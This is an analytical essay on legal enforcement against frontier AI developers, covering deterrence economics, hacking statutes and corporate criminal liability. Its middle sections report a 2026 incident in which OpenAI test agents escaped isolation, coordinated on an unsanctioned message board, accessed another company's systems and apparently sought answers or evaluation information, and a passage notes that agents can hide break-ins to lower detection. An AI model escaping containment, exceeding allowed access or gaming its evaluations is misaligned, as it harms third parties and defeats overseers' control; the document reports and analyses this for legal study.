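# Enforcing the law against AI developers: jurisdiction, fines, prison and the deterrence of catastrophic AI development

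## The steps between an AI law and a punished developer

Governments have begun to write laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes define these companies by size. In California, a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one also has revenues above $500 million a year. Some of these laws require safety plans and incident reports, and some proposals would ban certain systems. All of them rely on the threat of punishment. What would have to be true for such a law to stop a company that stands to gain greatly from training a dangerous model?

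An AI law can deter a company only if somebody has the legal power to catch and punish the company. Even then, the company may calculate that breaking the law is worth the punishment.

### What catastrophic AI development means

Catastrophic AI development is building or releasing an AI system in a way that creates a risk of mass death or very large damage. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). Lost share value does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes harm from information that was already public in similar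 form, and the lawful activities of the federal government.

Misuse is the most familiar route to such a harm. A person uses a model to cause destruction, for instance by getting expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the legal questions do not depend on who is right. SB 53 covers some of these scenarios. Its definition includes models that evade the control of their developer or user, and models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out cyberattacks or do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

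Some legislators want to go further and make it an offence to create a sufficiently capable system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed federal bill, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

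A prosecutor's evidence would vary across these cases. Misuse leaves a victim and usually a human criminal, with the developer only indirectly involved. A loss of control may leave a victim but no human who chose the harmful act. A company would breach a ban on superintelligence before anyone was harmed, and the evidence would be a measurement of what its system can do.

### From the rule to the payment

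A developer might train a model in one country, find in its own tests that the model resists shutdown, omit this from its public safety report and sell access worldwide. The developer would be punished only if six steps all succeeded.

A rule has to cover what the developer did. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the omission may well be a violation. The training probably did not violate the act, which does not ban training a dangerous model. A developer that published its assessments, reported its incidents and followed its own safety framework could go ahead with the training.

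The next step is attribution, which means legally treating an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person or company. This is harder when software performs the act. In a survey of AI and criminal liability, Samiul Huq relays an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an autonomous system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape criminal liability if the prosecution cannot prove the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. Real incidents now raise the problem of attribution too. In 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

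The state also needs two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is its authority to apply its law to the conduct, which can extend to some conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to seize property, make arrests and collect fines, which normally stops at the border. A state can therefore have a valid claim against a foreign developer but lack the authority to send officers abroad to enforce it.

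Someone then has to discover the violation. In this example, the proof is in the developer's internal test logs. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and it protects employees responsible for such risks who disclose a danger to the authorities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 39 absolute prohibitions on AI elsewhere and found that 27 specified no detection mechanism. Police and regulators may still detect violations through their general powers of investigation, but they usually use those powers only once they suspect something.

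Discovering a violation achieves little unless some body can impose a sanction. Five of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* study had no enforcement powers, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty.

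The last step is collecting the money. A company may never pay what a court orders because it keeps its assets abroad or has too few of them. A defendant that cannot pay for the full harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets has no further effect on it.

A developer is punished only if every step succeeds, so the chance of punishment is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented figures of 80% each for coverage, attribution, jurisdiction, discovery and the imposing of a sanction, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and any fine would still have to be collected. If a statute gives nobody a way to discover violations, the chance of punishment is close to zero, however severe the penalty.

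### Civil, administrative and criminal sanctions

A civil sanction follows a lawsuit. The claimant may be a victim seeking damages, which compensate for a loss, or a public authority seeking a civil penalty, which goes to the state and need not match any loss. The claimant ordinarily has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

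Whether victims' lawsuits are enough to enforce a law depends on who knows who caused the injury. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, point out that when victims know who injured them, a right to damages makes use of that knowledge. When they do not know, or the culprit is hard to find, society may need public investigators and prosecutors. People injured by a weapon made with AI assistance would seldom know which model was used, and when a developer conceals a test result, there is no victim yet to sue.

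A regulator imposes an administrative sanction under its own powers, usually with a right of appeal to a court. The sanction may be a fine, a suspended licence or an order to change a product. Regulators can often move faster than courts, but they may also enforce a rule less strictly than its wording suggests. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes enforcement policies under which a firm that followed official guidance only has to correct the failure going forward. On this account, an apparently absolute duty becomes in practice something like due diligence, which is still a stricter standard than reasonable care.

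A criminal sanction requires a prosecution, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, mens rea (a mental state such as intent, knowledge or recklessness). But it allows a court to send people to prison, and a conviction carries a stigma that a regulator's fine lacks. Sanders and Casar chose criminal sanctions. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which they compare in their summary to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

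### Acting before the harm or after it

Ex post rules, such as damages and punishment for an accident, apply after harm has occurred, while ex ante rules, such as licences, inspections and compulsory safety tests, apply beforehand. An ex ante rule still needs every step of enforcement, since a company can ignore a licence requirement, but it lets the authority act on a breach without waiting for harm.

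The size of the sanction depends heavily on whether the state punishes the risky act or the harm it causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the state can punish a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or wait and punish it for a spill. Suppose that releasing a certain AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that the state always catches the developer. A sanction imposed only after the damage must be the full $1 billion to make the developer bear the cost of the risk. A sanction for the release itself need only equal the expected harm of $1 million, which far more companies can pay. But someone has to estimate the probability to set that sanction, and expected harm can be hard to calculate, whereas actual harm may be easy to measure once it has happened.

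Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer. No company could pay for the worst outcomes of catastrophic AI development, which favours rules that apply beforehand. But developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours leaving the precautions to them and holding them liable for the results. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information, and liability is weaker when defendants cannot pay or are never sued.

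### Becker's condition

Even if every step works, a law can fail if the gain from breaking it is large enough. The standard way to think about this comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). It treats crime as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere.

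Let G be the gain from the offence, S the sanction expressed in money and p the probability that punishment follows. With probability p the offender ends up with G − S, and with probability 1 − p the offender keeps all of G. On average, the offence is worth

p(G − S) + (1 − p)G = G − pS.

The threat deters a calculating offender when this is negative, that is, when

p × S > G.

The product p × S is the expected sanction. The inequality applies to an offender who cares only about the average outcome and would gain nothing extra from the lawful alternative. Becker's own formula is more general and also covers people who like or dislike risk.

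With p = 0.1 and S = $1 million, the expected sanction is $100,000, so the law deters only violations worth less than $100,000 to the violator. A company that expects to make $5 million from the violation goes ahead. Better detection alone would not deter it, because even certain punishment costs it only $1 million. With p still at 0.1, the sanction would have to exceed $50 million to deter the company.

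The right size of S depends on the law's purpose. Polinsky and Shavell's formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a harm of $1 million that the state detects one time in ten calls for a fine of $10 million. Such a fine works as a price, because the offender pays for the damage on average and offends only when the gain is greater than the harm. A legislature that wants to prevent the conduct entirely, as with a ban on superintelligence, has to base the punishment on the gain instead. Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, the probability of conviction could be raised close to 1 and punishments could be "made to exceed the gain".

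In the inequality, doubling the probability and doubling the sanction have the same effect. Detection costs money and a larger fine costs the state very little, so Becker finds that the cheapest policy for offenders who are indifferent to risk is to impose enormous fines rarely. Real offenders may not be indifferent to risk. He cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of punishment did, and he interprets this as a sign that the offenders preferred risk. Those felonies were crimes like burglary and robbery, so the studies are weak evidence about how a board of directors weighs the risk of punishment.

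Legal mistakes also weaken the threat. Suppose a court wrongly acquits a guilty company with probability *a* and wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability *c*. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies that the effective threat then falls to p(1 − *a* − *c*)S. With *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the $100,000 in the example shrinks to $70,000. Wrongful convictions matter because a company that may be punished even if it obeys the law gains less by obeying.

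The value of p can also vary. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, and lets the probability of detection rise with the amount of text copied. Finite penalties can then deter the copying completely, as long as detection is reliable. Someone who distils a rival's commercial model generally has to query the rival's own service, where the rival can watch for it. Detection is harder when a company trains a dangerous model in its own data centre, because that leaves no such trail with anyone else.

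### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Becker's condition assumes that offenders respond to costs and benefits, though Becker notes that they need not have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. But a founder who sincerely believes that the model is safe will not expect the penalty to apply. In a company, the person who makes the decision may also not be the one who pays the fine, so a fine large enough to deter the firm can leave the executive's own incentives largely unchanged.

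The developer must also be able to pay the fine. A $50 billion fine against a company with $5 billion in assets deters no more than a $5 billion fine. This is one reason Polinsky and Shavell keep prison as a last resort. Fines cost society less, so imprisonment makes sense only once fines have exhausted the offender's wealth, and then only if the harm it prevents is great enough.

Punishment also requires that the developer and a court still exist. We can assume this for ordinary crimes, but it may not be true after an irreversible loss of control or deaths on a large enough scale. If either is gone, p is zero however large S is, so any sanction meant to influence the developer has to take effect before the catastrophe.

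## Who is guilty when an AI agent commits the offence

A prosecutor in a serious criminal case normally has to prove both a forbidden act, such as entering another company's computers without permission, and the mental state that the offence requires, known as mens rea. A witness who gives false evidence commits perjury only if they know or believe that the statement is false. The defendant must also be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that has its own rights and duties.

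An AI agent is a system that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, often without supervision. It can perform the forbidden act, but it is not a legal person. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that this means nobody can sue or prosecute it. Fines and prison would not work on it either, because it has no money or liberty to lose. A prosecutor has to find a human or a company behind the agent and prove that they had the required state of mind, whatever the agent itself "knew".

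### Liability gaps

The Law Commission calls it a "liability gap" when an AI system does harm and no natural or legal person is liable. The investor example that Huq relays comes from the Commission's paper. In that example, an AI system handles all of a company's communications with investors and has learned that people sign more readily when it misdescribes the products.

Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to induce someone to invest by making a false statement knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know that any particular statement was false, because nobody checked. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware of a risk that the system would send false statements, and that taking this risk was unreasonable. A company that had tested the system carefully could answer that it had not foreseen the risk, or had thought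 it remote. If the prosecution can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody has committed the offence, even though investors signed agreements because of the false statements.

Causation can also create a gap in liability, because a defendant might argue that the system's unpredicted output was an intervening cause, an event that breaks the chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The Law Commission considers a related argument about foreseeability, using the example of a household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. In a negligence claim, even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the victim does not have to show that the maker foresaw exactly how the injury would happen. These rules weaken the argument the maker could make that it could not have foreseen the injury, but it may still win by showing that it took every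 reasonable precaution.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored expert group, thinks the common law is well placed to deal with such civil claims, although gaps may emerge over proof of causation, according to the Law Gazette. Criminal law is harder to extend because so many offences depend on what the defendant knew or intended.

The Law Commission does not assume that every gap needs filling. The law already leaves some harms unpunished when nobody was at fault. A gap matters most for deterrence when a developer could have prevented the harm but had no legal reason to.

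### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

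*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's analysis, dates the escape to 9 July and the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause some days later.

OpenAI then asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). METR found that more than 1,200 agents, parallel instances of the models under test, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). About 700 of those agents carried out the attack.

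In both accounts of the break-in, no human had asked for it, but the accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that the policy researcher Soham Mehta, speaking at a panel in Washington in October, said the agents wanted information about how their performance was being evaluated.

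OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the underlying behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier.

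### Testing the incident against the hacking statute

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that the agents' conduct would probably fall within the Act if a human had done it. Hugging Face's machines were "protected computers", a term that covers almost any computer connected to the internet, and the company had not authorised the access. The dispute would be about state of mind, for which the Act's main offences have different requirements.

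| Provision | Conduct | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission | Intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access | Reckless |
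| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access | None required |

**"Intentionally accesses."** The information offence in (a)(2) best fits what the agents did. "Damage" in the Act means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file does not obviously do that. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports that the agents reached internal infrastructure but that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. But the offence also requires that somebody intended the access. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack targets inside an isolated test, which is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face.

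**"Knowingly causes."** Under (a)(5)(A), the prosecution need not prove access. A prosecutor might argue that by knowingly starting the agents, OpenAI knowingly caused the transmission of whatever commands they later sent. Even if a court accepted this broad reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant intended the damage, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

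Cohen and colleagues see more promise in (a)(5)(B), the "recklessly causes damage" provision. They suggest a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to have a highly capable model exploit vulnerabilities with its safeguards deliberately disabled and some link to the outside world. The warning signs would help to prove awareness of the risk. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* might also help, because one of its headings states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. In its defence, OpenAI could point out that it had cut the models off from the open internet except for one link through a proxy.

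But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have "intentionally" accessed the computer. Proof that OpenAI ran the test with extreme carelessness would therefore establish the state of mind required for the damage but not for the access. The same problem arises under (a)(5)(C), which requires no particular state of mind about the damage but still requires intentional access. Hugging Face would also face this problem in a civil lawsuit under the Act, since a victim can sue only over a violation.

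### Whose intent could fill the gap

An employee could supply the missing intent. Someone who watched the agents enter Hugging Face and deliberately kept them running would be much closer to intending the access than someone who designed the test. The next difficulty would be attributing that employee's state of mind to the company.

A second possibility is to treat the agent's goal-directed behaviour as the company's own intention, but the law of agency does not go that far. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. This makes it hard for a company to disown what its software does, but does not show that the company meant it to happen. Similarly, a driver whose parked car rolls into a neighbour's garage may have to pay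 for the damage without having intended it.

Wilful blindness might also help a prosecutor. Just Security describes it as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful, and courts can accept it in place of actual knowledge. A prosecutor could make this argument against a developer that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning where its agents went. Overlooking warnings is ordinarily not enough, because an inattentive company has not deliberately avoided anything. A company that keeps running the same kind of agent after repeated break-ins is in a weaker position, because courts sometimes treat a result as intended if the defendant knew it was practically certain.

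Schneier asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI, and how the case differs from that of the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of the worm's author, Robert Tappan Morris, although he had not meant to cause the damage. The court held that the statute, as it then stood, required only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris met that requirement because he had written the worm to enter other people's computers, even though he misjudged how fast it would multiply. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its agents contained.

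Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 ruling that allowed a claim to proceed against a manufacturer whose remote software update had damaged a car's system. In that case too, the company had deliberately sent the update. Both cases support liability for unintended damage, but neither deals with unintended access. They would be even harder to apply to an incident that Anthropic disclosed shortly after OpenAI's. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left test environments online, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

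The Act works more normally when a human directs the agent. Wu recounts that in March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon. Users had asked for the access and Perplexity had built its product to provide it, so the argument on appeal was about authorisation. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, asks whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when the user agrees to the agent's visit but Amazon does not.

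President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leaves the difficulty in place, because it tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", which assumes that a person is using the AI for that purpose. British law has a similar weakness. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that the UK's hacking statute dates from 1990, before anyone had thought of such agents, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing one should be an offence in itself.

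### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has dealt with one part of the problem, in civil cases. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill that created the section, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

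The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It stops a developer from shifting blame to its agent by presenting it as an independent wrongdoer. Courts might have rejected this defence even without the prohibition. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal had already refused to treat an airline's chatbot as responsible for its own bad advice.

Section 1714.46 expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer that may not argue that the AI acted on its own may still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do, and in many cases the same evidence will support both arguments. The claimant must also still prove every element of the claim. If a computer-crime statute requires knowing access, a developer that denies knowledge is disputing one of those elements, and the claimant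 must still prove it. This matters for one of the lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents' conduct, which relies on California's computer-crime law. The section has no effect on criminal prosecutions.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A federal bill would go further and extend the hacking statute to AI agents, with one standard for the operators who run an agent and another for the developers who build it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. The day before, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told a Senate hearing that current law is hard to apply to AI hacking that no human intended, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

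According to MeriTalk's summary of the bill, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

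Under the developer standard, prosecutors in the Hugging Face case would no longer need to find anyone who intended the break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, because it was measuring that ability. The argument would be about whether the isolation, monitoring and other safeguards were reasonable, and the missed warnings would be central to it.

The operator standard is less clear. Recklessness ordinarily means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A court can apply familiar law if recklessness describes the operator's decision to run the agent, but if it describes the agent, the court would have to decide what it means for software to consciously take a risk. Hawley's own outline supports the first reading, since it says users should be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations,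 Liability Rules*. Accounts also differ on what the operator must know. In MeriTalk's summary the operator knowingly runs the agent, while 葉 describes an operator who knows that the agent will cause the damage, which would be much harder to prove.

The strongest objection is to the words "had reason to know", which allow a criminal conviction of a developer that did not know of the danger but should have. That standard is closer to negligence than to the usual mens rea. Speakers at the October panel warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent broke the law. Supporters can reply that the developer would be guilty of its own failure to take precautions, and that the bill does not treat the developer as having intended the hack. Congress has also punished carelessness before, for example by making some negligent pollution a crime under the Clean Water Act.

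The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that manipulated a market or helped to make a weapon. It is also not yet law. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced it, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes".

### Punishing the AI system

Some scholars would take action against the AI system as well as the people behind it. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy argued that an AI system could be criminally liable. On his account, a system that receives and processes facts can have knowledge in the legal sense, and one that pursues an aim can have intent. He also adapted the punishments, so that deleting the software would correspond to the death penalty and taking it out of use for a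 fixed period would correspond to prison.

The usual objection to convicting the AI agent itself is that punishment expresses blame and imposes a loss, so software that cannot understand blame or feel loss is the wrong target. A conviction might even help the developer by giving the public something else to condemn. Defenders of the idea reply that courts regularly convict companies, which have no feelings either.

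Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch develop this reply in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that punishing AI would be coherent and could do some good, partly because owners of valuable systems would take care not to lose them. They still reject the idea because modest changes to criminal law and wider civil liability could achieve much the same with fewer drawbacks. Their conclusion seems right for frontier developers. If the owner's loss is what deters, the state can impose that loss on the owner directly. It is also unclear whom a court would convict when 700 instances of a few models carry out one attack.

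### Changing the agent's calculation

In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor define a hard AI crime as one for which no human is at fault and the AI system cannot be held responsible either. They propose deterring the system the way Becker's theory says the law deters people. A system that weighs gains against losses will respond to a sanction if its calculation counts the sanction as a loss, whether or not the system deserves blame.

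Suppose an agent's training rewards it with 10 points for completing a task, and it could do so by breaking into a server. If monitors detect half of all break-ins and the agent loses 30 points for each one detected, a break-in earns 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 points on average, and the agent should learn to avoid it. But if the agent can lower the chance of detection to 20% by hiding the break-in, the average rises to 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points, and training favours breaking in.

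This is the main weakness of the approach. By Mehta's account of the July incident, the agents looked for information about their own evaluation because being caught cheating was a threat to them. A defender can reply that a developer can watch an AI system far more closely than the police can watch a person, and can repeat the penalty over thousands of training runs. The developer can also withhold the network access or credentials that the offence requires. Such restrictions do not depend on what the agent calculates, but they can fail, as OpenAI's isolation did.

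### Building agents that refuse

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose designing agents to refuse illegal acts even when a user orders one. The agents would themselves have duties under core parts of criminal and constitutional law, at least in high-stakes uses such as government work. The law could impose these duties without giving agents the rights of a person.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers no longer need to translate statutes into code, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. This is their reply to the objection that law is too vague, and varies too much from place to place, to program into a machine. Many cases are also easy. An agent can recognise that it should not break into another company's servers without a subtle theory of authorisation.

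The harder objection is that an agent can recognise a law and still break it. OpenAI concluded that the July breach was as much a failure of alignment, in which the models did not behave as their developer intended, as a failure of security. A legislature cannot produce a reliable solution by ordering one, but it can require developers to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. This moves the legal duty back to a company that a court can punish. A rule limited to deployment would still have missed the agents that entered Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test. Their safeguards had been reduced, and a developer that wants to measure how well a model can hack has a reason to suppress its refusals.

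## How a company is convicted, and whose knowledge counts

A company can act and know things only through people. To convict one, a prosecutor has to attribute a person's act and state of mind to it, and countries differ on whose can count. In the United States, almost any employee's can. For decades, English law counted only the people at the very top, but since June 2026 a senior manager's crime has counted too, whatever the offence.

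Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer notices in old test logs that a model keeps finding ways out of its isolated environment. A manager on another team, who believes the isolation works, approves a hacking test of the same model with reduced safeguards. The researcher has not heard about the test. The model's agents escape and damage another company's servers.

Suppose also that a new law makes it a crime to run an AI agent knowing that it is likely to break into other people's computers. (The existing American hacking statute would not apply, because nobody intended the access.) The researcher knew of the danger, but the manager ran the test without knowing of it. Neither has committed the offence, but the company may have.

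### The American rule

American courts apply respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job, intending to benefit the company. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, but it paid back 5 cents on sugar bound for a Detroit dealer to keep the dealer from shipping by water. Federal law banned such rebates. The assistant traffic manager had authority to set rates, and the trial court fined him $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

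The railroad objected that its directors had never authorised a crime and that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that the company had profited from the rebates and could act only through its agents. It added that the ban could not be enforced while the law punished only individuals, because the benefit went to the companies that employed them. The same argument about deterrence applies to AI. If only the engineer who runs a reckless test is punished, the developer keeps whatever it gained from the test.

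In *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* (2010), the philosopher and lawyer John Hasnas calls the decision a serious mistake because convicting one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethical basis of criminal law. Under the rule, a company that trained its staff carefully can be as guilty as one that encouraged them to offend. Prosecutors and sentencing judges can take this difference into account, but a jury applying the rule strictly cannot.

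In the example, respondeat superior alone does not convict the developer, because it requires an employee who is guilty and there is none.

### Adding up what employees know

The doctrine of collective knowledge might fill the gap. Its best-known statement is in *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no report.

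The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

On this reasoning, the developer in the example knew from the researcher that the model escapes, and from the manager that the test would go ahead with reduced safeguards. Together those facts may amount to knowing that a break-in was likely, so the company could be guilty even though neither employee is. Similarly, the jury in the bank's trial convicted the bank but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers of the charges it considered.

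The court in the bank's case allowed employees' knowledge to be added together, but not their intentions. The offence required wilfulness, so the jury had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. There was evidence of both. A teller testified that a head teller had once deliberately failed to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff had also suspected that he was a bookmaker avoiding the reporting rule. The case is therefore weaker authority than it first appears for convicting a company whose employees were all innocent.

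Another federal appeals court was more sceptical in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case. It refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew.

Under these limits, adding up everything OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face incident might show that the company knew its models could escape, but not that it intended them to enter Hugging Face. The missed warnings look more like organisational indifference. But the bank was indifferent to a specific legal duty to file reports, and the hacking statute contains no comparable duty to contain an AI agent.

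Collective knowledge suits a reporting law such as California's SB 53 better, because its 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. If one engineer sees that a model has escaped and another sees unexplained damage, it is unclear when the developer "discovered" the incident. SB 53's penalties are civil, and a California court would not have to follow a federal ruling about banks, but it could use that ruling's reasoning to find that the 15 days began before any single employee understood what had happened.

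### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English courts traditionally used the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if someone who was its "directing mind and will" committed the crime. In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's.

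In practice only board members met the test, according to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that courts sometimes decided that even a chief executive lacked the necessary authority. The British government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that prosecutors struggled to find anyone who met the test in large companies with many decision-makers, whereas a small firm may have one or two easily identified directors who oversee everything. The rule therefore protected large companies most, which made it poorly suited to deterring frontier developers.

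Parliament relaxed the test in December 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the relaxed test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Job titles do not matter, so the head of model training or of cyber testing at a frontier developer could well qualify.

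As under the American rule, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took good precautions, although Osborne Clarke expect prosecutors to consider its compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Section 250 is harsher than the American rule in that the senior manager need not have meant the crime to benefit the company. If a research director stole a dangerous model and sold it for private gain, an American prosecutor would have difficulty holding the developer liable. A British prosecutor might succeed if the director had acted within their apparent authority, even though the developer was the victim. McNeill (2025), in *Getting corporates in the dock*, criticises the new test for putting deterrence ahead of strict legal fairness.

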